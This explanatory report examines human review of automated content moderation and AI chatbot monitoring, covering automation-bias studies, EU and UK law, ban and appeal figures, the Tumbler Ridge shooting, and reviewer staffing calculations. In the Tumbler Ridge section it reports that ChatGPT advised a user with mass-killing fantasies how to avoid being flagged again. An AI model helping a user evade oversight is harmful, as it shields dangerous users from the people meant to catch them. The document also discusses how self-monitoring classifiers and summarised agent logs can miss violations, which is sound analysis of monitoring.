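| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Plausible mistakes, such as naming a closely related law, misled people most. The arguments on both sides took longer to use (a median of 236 seconds against 204 when the AI was right) and didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) had already found a similar danger with a much weaker model, whose explanations led people to misjudge about 20 percent of tweets. It also found that showing explanations for both verdicts could reduce the risk.

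These results also indicate when human review is worth having. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, people who see one suggestion are right in 0.867q + 0.46(1 − q) of them, and people who see both sides are right in 0.82q + 0.74(1 − q). The first group is more accurate than the AI alone only if q is below about 78 percent, and the second only if q is below about 80 percent. If the AI had been right 95 percent of the time, both groups would have made the final decisions worse. At every q where either group would have improved on the AI, showing both sides would have worked better than showing one suggestion. Trained reviewers should still be useful at a higher q, but for the same reason it makes sense to send them the cases where the software is least reliable.

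Professionals seem harder to mislead. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 short English posts. They saw no explanation for a third of the posts, the rule the post supposedly broke for another third, and the harmful words marked and labelled for the rest. About 10 percent of the posts were harmless, and another 10 percent broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation.

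Neither type of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy, even on the posts with wrong explanations. Marked words saved moderators 1.34 of the 18.14 seconds they spent on an average post. However, the study measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, and the explanations weren't the fluent arguments a current LLM can write.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar division. Nine of the studies it covered reported automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, so experiments with crowdworkers may exaggerate the problem. But reviewers at an outsourcing firm, who have half a minute per post, may be more like hurried crowdworkers than like doctors treating their own patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*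 (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI also matter. In the emissions experiment, people who viewed AI more favourably let more of its errors through, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. A platform may therefore improve review more by recruiting some people who are sceptical of AI than by paying reviewers for accuracy.

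Machine advice can also correct human bias. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses. People without advice favoured the more powerful side in several ways. Advice labelled as coming from AI reduced most of these biases, but it strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers based the advice on real moderators' judgments, so it may have been better than the advice a platform's model would give.

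Deference is most harmful when the platform also uses the reviews to measure its software. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of them with an LLM's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model's F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories when the researchers scored it against these labels. A platform that asks reviewers to approve a model's verdicts and then treats the approvals as correct answers could record a similar improvement without any change in the model.

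However, hiding everything the software has found would waste useful work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared people with an AI fact-checker at judging the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Also showing them the AI's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 percent, which implies that they got about 85 percent of those sentences right.

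People relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence as well as the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing overseers the machine's confidence at the moment of decision, but this result suggests withholding it until they have formed their own view. The benefit of showing only the evidence disappeared as people gained practice, so a platform would have to repeat the test.

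### Can required oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks laws that require human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They follow wrong advice from algorithms, and the power to override it doesn't solve this because they also override good advice. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, so an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it.

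Green would require an agency to prove, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that evidence. Most of the argument concerns government, but it also applies to platforms. A company that promises to keep people in charge of its riskiest decisions gets credit for the promise even if those people rarely change anything. Speaking about platforms in 2025, Green said that overseers often have many cases and little time (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

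Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman accept most of this evidence in one of the best replies to it, Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They argue against having a person glance at every disputed decision, and would rather have a smaller, better-paid team study representative samples and fix the causes of errors. They make an exception for users who lose a whole account, who they think should be able to talk to a person.

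Another reply to Green is that there is evidence oversight can work. Google DeepMind's combination of people and AI did better than either alone, and bad explanations didn't noticeably mislead Snapchat's moderators. Both results depended on conditions that a legal requirement for "human review" doesn't guarantee, such as well-chosen cases or experienced staff. Green's objection is therefore strong against a rule that only requires a person to be involved, but much weaker against a review that has passed the tests above. Those tests also provide the kind of evidence Green wants institutions to produce.

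### What the law requires

EU and UK law requires human involvement at several points, but none of these rules sets the number of reviewers a moderation system needs.

| Rule | Main requirement | Relevance to moderation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | Direct, but only after a user complains |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 15 and 42 | Platforms publish error rates and details of their reviewers | Direct |
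| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on important decisions made solely by software | Probably some account closures, few single posts |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards where a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement" | Similar to the GDPR |
| UK Online Safety Act codes | Enough resources to meet the platform's own policies and targets | Direct |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk AI | Not ordinary moderation |

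Article 20 of the DSA covers complaints about removals, suspensions and decisions to leave reported content up. Platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The original moderation decision can still be fully automated.

Griffin and Stallman argue in a Verfassungsblog article that staff needn't read each complaint. Under the law's explanatory text, complaint-handling systems are subject to human review, and they take this to mean review of the system as a whole. Their reading is plausible, but the legal provision itself bars decisions made solely by automated means, so a court could still require human involvement in each decision.

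The half-yearly DSA reports must cover reviewers' qualifications and languages, which helps outsiders judge their competence. But platforms don't have to publish how long reviewers spend on each case, or how often they reach the same decision as the classifier when its decision is hidden from them.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Removing one comment will rarely be serious enough, but closing an account that someone relies on for income, as with the Hansons' English-teaching business, might be. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* quotes guidance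 from the UK's data-protection regulator that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having a person rubber-stamp decisions.

The UK has since replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Companies may make more of these decisions than before, with stricter limits on those involving sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. They must tell people about significant decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" by time, training or results, though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

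The Online Safety Act's codes, written by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, come closest to a staffing rule. Under the code on illegal content, large or riskier services should set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and provide enough resources to meet them. They should also plan for surges in demand and for the languages of their UK users. Since a platform sets its own targets, it largely determines how many people it needs. It may also use measures other than the code's if it can show that they fulfil its legal duties.

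Article 14 of the AI Act contains the most detailed description of oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. But the article applies only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as hiring and policing, which don't include ordinary content moderation. For certain remote biometric identification systems, it also usually requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to set a minimum number of reviewers where they thought the risk justified it.

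### What happened when MPs asked TikTok for evidence

TikTok's plan to cut more than 400 jobs in London tested how much the public can find out under these rules. Unions and online safety campaigners wrote a letter, published as TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, asking a House of Commons committee to investigate. They feared for users' safety and called the cuts union-busting, because TikTok had announced them eight days before staff were due to vote on union recognition. TikTok rejected the union-busting charge. According to Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts*, it said about a third of the affected jobs were in a team whose work includes labelling data.

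The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, gave TikTok until 10 November 2025 to state the scale of the cuts, say whether it had assessed the risks and explain how it would replace the work. TikTok answered on 7 November that its analysis pointed to faster and better moderation. MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025) summarises the committee's complaint that TikTok supplied neither the data nor a risk assessment.

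TikTok called the criticism inaccurate. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), the company cited published figures showing that, of the violating content it removed, over 99 percent was taken down before anyone reported it and more than 90 percent before anyone viewed it. These figures are good evidence of speed, but they cover only the content TikTok removed, so they would be just as high if it had missed half of all violations. To answer the committee, TikTok would have needed to compare misses and wrongful removals by the London teams with those of whatever replaced them.

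The cuts may have been safe, but the committee could do little more than publish the letter and criticise it. Onwurah called on the government and Ofcom to act.

### What auditors check

The DSA has a stronger mechanism, because the largest platforms must have an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. The share of negative opinions on the duty to tell users the outcome of their complaint without undue delay rose from 15 percent to 24 percent in a year. Across the rules on complaints, auditors objected mainly to delays, missing information about further remedies, and platforms that restricted the disputed content or account data too early.

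On Article 20(6), which requires qualified human supervision, 90 percent of the audit opinions were positive and none was negative. The law sets no standard for how many wrong decisions the supervising staff should catch, so an auditor can confirm that qualified staff supervise complaints without finding out how many they would catch. Deadlines are much easier to check, which may be why auditors found more failures to meet them.

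Auditors also found that some platforms hadn't published accuracy figures for each EU language. They gave three negative opinions on the article that requires these figures, and seven positive opinions with comments. The auditors for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the number of open European Commission investigations.

### What the Oversight Board and the EFF recommend

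*Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, from Meta's Oversight Board, calls for continual checks of how well automated systems work for the users most at risk, and for companies to share the gains from new models beyond English-speaking countries. Both recommendations would expose failures that averages hide, but the checks need people who know the languages and communities concerned.

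In its eight recommendations, the EFF says that automation should help reviewers, not replace them, and that humans should promptly decide every appeal after users have had a chance to explain the context. It also wants regular bias audits, especially for conflict zones and less common languages, and equally careful audits of outside contractors. But it opposes laws that dictate a platform's technical and design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression, or that effectively force platforms to automate.

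Whether people could decide every appeal depends on how long each review takes. At 30 seconds each, TikTok's 15.4 million EU complaints from the second half of 2025 would take about 128,000 hours, or roughly 140 people working full time for six months. At five minutes each, they would take nearly 1,400 people, more than a third of TikTok's EU reviewers. TikTok could staff a quick look at every appeal, but Griffin and Stallman expect that kind of review to become rubber-stamping. It could instead spend five minutes on each appeal from someone who has lost an account and on each of a random sample of the rest.

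## How do AI companies review what their own models produce?

A company that runs a chatbot has to monitor both users' requests and its model's answers. Its monitoring has the same structure as a platform's, but the company also has to decide when to tell the police about something a user has written only in private. OpenAI and Anthropic have described most of this process but have published much less about how well it works.

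### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's flagging software includes classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a case before producing a decision. As OpenAI described the process in April 2026, reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can ban the user, dismiss the case or escalate it to a more detailed investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. If the company sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

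It isn't clear how many flagged conversations people read. The April description says trained staff assess whatever the software flags, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, says only that they "may review" it. OpenAI's public commitment to human review of appeals has also weakened, though its practice may not have changed. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that a person reviewed appeals from banned users, and that the violations behind bans were typically found through manual review. Its 2026 pages mention reviewing appeals but don't say that a person does it.

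Software can impose some penalties without a human reviewer. By 2024, OpenAI had software that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could cut off access. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that several such endings could lead to a temporary pause of the account. Ending a harmless chat by mistake affects the user little. But OpenAI already alerts parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it plans similar alerts for pauses, so a mistake could cause the teenager trouble at home.

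Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as versions of its chatbot model, Claude, that it has prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, with several running during the same conversation. Such a classifier should be good at understanding disguised requests, but it may miss the same violations as the model it monitors. If Claude answers a dangerous question because it looks innocent, another Claude model may also classify it as innocent. Special training could reduce this overlap, but LLM judges are known to overrate models from their own company, so Anthropic has good reason to measure the overlap.

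Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 gives detailed figures on reviewers and accuracy. It covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini chatbot.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. The first row below comes from Anthropic (2025) and the last from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The middle row is Anthropic's data as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

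| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate | Restored, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

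The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have increased. Anthropic's 2026 page counts bans for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, while its 2025 pages mentioned only the usage policy. Without a breakdown by reason, outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million users asked for something dangerous. Facebook's account closures, mostly of presumably fake accounts, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

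The success rate of appeals tripled, although users appealed about 3.5 percent of bans in both periods. The bans may have become less accurate. Anthropic may also have granted appeals more readily, or imposed more bans that users can easily disprove, such as those based on location. If it decided every appeal correctly and wrongly banned users were three times as likely to appeal as the rest, about 430,000 of the bans (3.8 percent) were wrong. If those users were ten times as likely to appeal, about 130,000 were wrong.

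OpenAI's main transparency page has no totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does say that the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads with known abuse images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar abuse. (The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total.) Most of Anthropic's reports therefore depend on images that someone had already identified. Very few involve abuse that software must recognise from a conversation, either because such abuse is rare on Claude or because the software misses it.

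Neither company's transparency page gives the number of reviewers, the time they spend on a case or an estimate of how much misuse goes undetected. Both companies file the EU's standard tables, which require an error rate, but Anthropic's cover only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings under "suspension" and counts several actions on one item separately. Any comparison with a platform's suspensions would therefore include some people whom OpenAI only warned.

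In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that a new version of its moderation model scored 42 percent better on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. That percentage doesn't show how many violations the model misses, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 and a rise from 0.65 to 0.92 are both improvements of 42 percent.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured.

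OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software flagged the account, and reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some safety staff wanted to alert the police and the company decided against it.

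In June 2025, the software found the account and people read it. The dispute is about the rule they applied. Requiring signs of imminent planning sets a high threshold, because someone who means to attack others need not tell a chatbot the target, the weapon or the date. OpenAI's criteria now allow for this, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. She also wrote that experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the change may have started before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary doesn't say whether it did.

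The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones*, who read large parts of the chat history, found long fantasies about mass killing. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but it also advised the user on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If they hadn't, detection failed, and more reviewers for flagged cases wouldn't have helped. Otherwise, either nobody reviewed the account or somebody reviewed it and left it open.

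Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act eight months before it, based on material in which OpenAI's reviewers had found no imminent plan.

After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI promised to provide direct contacts for the country's police, detect returning users better and periodically check the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The bill would also set up a Digital Safety Commission, according to its full title in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

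When British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California in September, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Sharma has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

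### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no total for earlier periods, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure whether the looser criteria produced more referrals, or how many of the referrals were justified.

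OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one of them about a farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of talking to ChatGPT over a two-month period about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so this referral wasn't one of the 200.

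The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators had only one side of the conversation. The meaning of a message like "Yes, tonight" depends on the question it answers, and that question may have come from the chatbot.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but, as Rijo notes, hasn't committed to publishing figures on bans, referrals by country or error rates. To judge the referral rule, outsiders would need to know how many referrals police considered well-founded. They would also need to know what happened to users whom reviewers considered referring but didn't, which OpenAI itself may rarely learn.

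### How private conversations differ from posts

The methods that platforms use to find their mistakes work less well for AI services.

| | Social media platform | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Strangers see many posts and can report them | Usually only the user sees the answer |
| Complaints | Authors contest removals, victims report harm | Banned users appeal, but someone who got the harmful answer they wanted stays silent |
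| Worst cases | Serious, but among many everyday violations | Rarer still, and one miss can cost lives |
| Amount to read | Mostly short posts, images and videos | Long conversations and the work of agents |
| Access | Reviewers can open most content | Privacy promises and contracts restrict it |

Anthropic's appeal figures include information about wrongful bans but not about violations that went undetected. User reports could reveal some of these, since people do receive harmful answers they didn't want. In a 2025 test, researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers. They received one reply within two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone may have read the other 19, but users who get no reply have little reason to report again.

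Random audits find few violations even on platforms, and for AI companies they become impractical. Suppose one conversation in ten million involves planning an attack (an invented rate). A company would have to read about 30 million random conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding one. It could instead oversample conversations that its software rates as risky, as Pinterest does with images. But the sample would then include few conversations that the software rates as harmless, which is where the violations it misses are.

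Planted cases are more practical because staff can write artificial conversations that end in a threat or a request for weapons. This doesn't expose anyone's private life and works no matter how rare real cases are, but it tests only for the kinds of misuse that staff thought of.

Reviewers can judge what a user asked a chatbot for and still not know how much harm followed. A threatening post is itself the harmful act, whereas a chat is often only a clue to something happening elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to write a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records to track people "classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk". OpenAI banned the account but couldn't confirm what technology the user intended to use or whether a Chinese government body had ever used such a tool.

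Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, also make review harder because they write so much. If an agent writes 500,000 words of commands, notes and messages during one task, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 33 hours to read them all. Another model can condense this text into a page, but the reviewer then judges only the summary. If the summary leaves out the one harmful step, even an attentive expert will approve the work.

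### The case against reading more conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, crimes and sexual lives, often because they can't face telling a person. Unlike someone posting on a platform, who has chosen an audience, a chatbot user may believe that nobody will read what they write. A stranger who reads the conversation therefore does some harm, even if they never misuse or repeat what they read. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove this harm. In the audit of 30 million conversations, almost everyone whose chats human reviewers read would be innocent.

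Reviewers' mistakes can do more harm when they lead to referrals. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. If reviewers refer nine of the ten and only 5 percent of the others, they will report about 500 people who would not have attacked anyone, or 98 percent of all referrals. A few of these people may get help they need, but others may have armed officers come to their door because they were writing a crime novel or venting about a boss.

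Closer monitoring could also reduce safety. People with violent or suicidal thoughts who expect to be reported to the police may stop talking to a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. They might switch to a model they can run at home, where no company sees their conversations. Companies would then lose the warnings that monitoring was supposed to provide, and would mostly be reading the conversations of people who had no reason to avoid monitoring.

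Governments also increasingly want the data that AI companies store. OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It received 146 in the next six months. Between the same two periods, requests for other data rose from 224 to 620, and emergency requests from 10 to 28. If US courts treated chats as the *Lowers* court treated files, human review would also widen what police can read without a warrant. A less democratic government could demand referrals for dissent through the same channel. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* notes that child safety has been used as a "cudgel" against privacy protections before, but describes the conflict between the two as partly a matter of framing.

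These arguments strongly support letting software do most of the reading. A classifier that discards everything it doesn't flag intrudes much less than a person does, though people may still censor themselves if they know it is there. The arguments are also strong against large random audits and a low threshold for calling the police, but much weaker against better review of cases that people already read. OpenAI's staff were already looking at the first Tumbler Ridge account, and asking an outside expert for a second opinion would have exposed almost no one else's private life.

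Zero-retention contracts prevent people from reviewing some conversations later, because the AI company agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this. Software can still check the text while the model is answering, but if it misses something, reviewers have no record to examine. The company also can't run an improved classifier over past conversations to see what the old one missed. It can test its software on planted cases or on conversations that other users agree to share, but those users probably use the model differently from customers with zero-retention contracts.

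## How many human reviewers does a monitoring system need?

To work out how many reviewers it needs, a service should estimate the volume and time per case for each kind of review work, then add up the hours. Reviewers have to decide escalated cases and appeals, do random audits, and label recent items to keep the software current. The service also needs reserve staff for surges. Two services that both automate 90 percent of their decisions may need very different teams, because one gets more appeals or works in more languages.

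### From cases to reviewers

For work that arrives every day, the calculation is

reviewers = (cases per day × minutes per case) / (productive minutes per reviewer × target utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of their available time that reviewers spend on cases, and the rest is slack for busy periods. Both the time spent on cases and the number of cases are harder to measure than they seem. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a program that Facebook built to simulate its review queues. They suggest estimating the inactive parts of a working day from signs such as an unused mouse and keyboard. Two users reporting the same post could create two cases, and a report about a page could create separate cases for many of its posts.

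A hypothetical AI service produces 100 million outputs a day. Its classifiers flag 100,000 of them, act on 90,000 automatically and escalate the other 10,000 to human reviewers. At 2 minutes each, the escalated cases take 20,000 minutes to review. A reviewer with 6 productive hours and a target utilisation of 80 percent spends 288 minutes a day on cases, so the service needs about 70 reviewers.

Users appeal 5 percent of the 90,000 automatic actions, and each appeal takes 5 minutes to review carefully. That adds 22,500 minutes of work a day, enough for about 78 reviewers. Appeals against automatic actions therefore take more reviewer time than the cases the software passes to people. The two tasks together require 148 reviewers on duty every day of the week. If each works five days, the service must employ about 207 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

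| Change to the assumptions | Reviewers for escalated cases | Reviewers for appeals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 78 | 148 |
| 30 seconds per escalated case | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| 5 minutes per escalated case | 174 | 78 | 252 |
| Users appeal 1% of actions | 70 | 16 | 86 |
| Users appeal 10% of actions | 70 | 156 | 226 |
| 5,000 escalated, 95,000 automatic | 35 | 82 | 117 |
| 1,000 escalated, 99,000 automatic | 7 | 86 | 93 |

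The appeal rates in the table are realistic, since users appealed about 3.5 percent of Anthropic's bans and 9.5 percent of Facebook's removals in the EU. The time per case matters even more. Cutting it from two minutes to 30 seconds lets a manager shrink the escalation team by three-quarters, but reviewers may then do little more than confirm what the software suggests. A staffing figure is therefore of little use unless the service also publishes how long a review takes.

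In the last row, software decides 99 percent of the flagged items instead of 90 percent. Work on escalated cases falls by 90 percent, but the total team shrinks by only 37 percent because more automatic actions lead to more appeals.

### Why a nearly full team falls behind

Paying for some reviewer time with no cases to fill it can keep decisions fast. Makhijani and colleagues simulated what would happen if Facebook gave reviewers in Texas one more queue. The change raised their workload by about 3 percent, from 1,601 to 1,653 of the 1,660 hours available, which increased utilisation from 96.4 to 99.6 percent. The average time between a case's arrival and its decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

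Delays grow quickly at high utilisation because reviewers can't save idle time for later. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't use that time on six cases that arrive together at eleven. The team can clear a queue only in the time left over from new cases. An hour's backlog takes about five hours to clear at 80 percent utilisation and about 100 hours at 99 percent, by which time other backlogs will have formed.

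Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a reviewer opens a case. The table assumes that cases arrive at random and take 2 minutes to review on average, with some taking much longer than others.

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
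| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes | 19 minutes |

Large teams cope much better, because when one reviewer is stuck on a long case, another is usually free. By the same theory, 70 reviewers sharing one queue could be busy 99 percent of the time with an average wait of under three minutes. Keeping them busy only 80 percent of the time would then be overcautious in normal conditions. But few services have a single queue. A reviewer who reads Slovak and knows about self-harm can't help with Turkish spam, so a team of 148 may in effect be dozens of teams of two or three. A service that works in many languages therefore needs more spare capacity than the total size of its team suggests.

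Choosing which cases to review first can limit the damage when there are too few reviewers. Makhijani and colleagues simulated two ways of doing this. With little review capacity, reviewers prevented more harm when they always took cases from the most important group of queues. With more capacity, it was better to reserve 40 percent of their picks for a less important group. The researchers warn that strict ranking can leave a low-priority queue with no reviews at all, so a shrinking team may stop reviewing some kinds of case while still handling the most urgent ones promptly.

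### Peaks and surges

A daily total also doesn't show how many reviewers are needed at busy hours. Suppose half of the 10,000 escalated cases arrive during six hours in the evening. The service then needs 35 reviewers in the evening and about 12 during each of the other three six-hour periods, which still comes to about 70 shifts. If it kept 35 reviewers on duty all day, it would need about 140 shifts. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) review staffing methods for demand that follows a predictable daily pattern, and find that standard queueing formulas need relatively little modification.

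An election or an attack is harder to plan for. Suppose the number of escalated cases doubles for three days. Working without a pause, 70 reviewers can handle 25,200 minutes of review work a day, but 40,000 minutes arrive. After three days, about 22,000 cases are waiting, and the team needs another eight or nine days to clear them. If the service had planned for 95 percent utilisation, it would have 59 reviewers, who would end the surge with 28,000 cases waiting and need about six weeks to catch up.

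Call centres often use a square-root rule, which adds spare staff in proportion to the square root of the workload. It works because random ups and downs partly cancel out in a large operation. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* shows that the rule no longer holds when the forecast is uncertain enough. The invented service's escalated cases and appeals would keep 118 people constantly busy. Random variation typically adds or removes work for about 11 people (the square root of 118), but a forecast that is 20 percent too low leaves the service about 24 people short. News events and deliberate attacks make a monitoring system's workload hard to forecast, so its reserve should depend mainly on how wrong past forecasts have been.

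The cheapest reserve reviewers are staff whose usual work can wait. Auditors and labellers can switch to reviewing cases for a few days without much harm, provided the auditors have recently practised on live cases. If audits and labelling stop for longer, the service loses the measurements they produce, as Facebook lost some of its measurements in 2020.

### How much a clean audit proves

The more unflagged items reviewers check at random, the lower the miss rate they can rule out. If they check 30,000 and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 unflagged items break the service's rules. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is 3 divided by the number of items checked.

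Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact version for small medical trials. If a share π of all items are violations, the chance that n random items include none is (1 − π)ⁿ. The limit is the value of π at which this chance is 5 percent:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for a large sample.

Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because no patient in a small trial had a bad reaction. The same caution applies here. The service has 99.9 million unflagged outputs a day. If 1 in 10,000 of them were violations, the system would miss about 10,000 a day, or one for every ten items it flags. Even if every flagged item were a real violation, recall could be as low as 91 percent.

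At one minute per item, this audit takes 500 hours. Auditors can schedule their own work and don't need slack for sudden arrivals, so each can work about 126 hours in a month of 21 working days. The table shows how the workload rises as the limit gets stricter.

| Rate that a clean audit rules out | Misses a day at that rate | Items to check | Hours | Reviewers for one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
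| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 50 | under 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 40 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 3 million | 50,000 | 397 |

A random audit for common violations takes little work. In half a week, four people would detect a system that misses 1 item in 1,000. But random audits are hopeless for finding rare and catastrophic violations, such as planning an attack.

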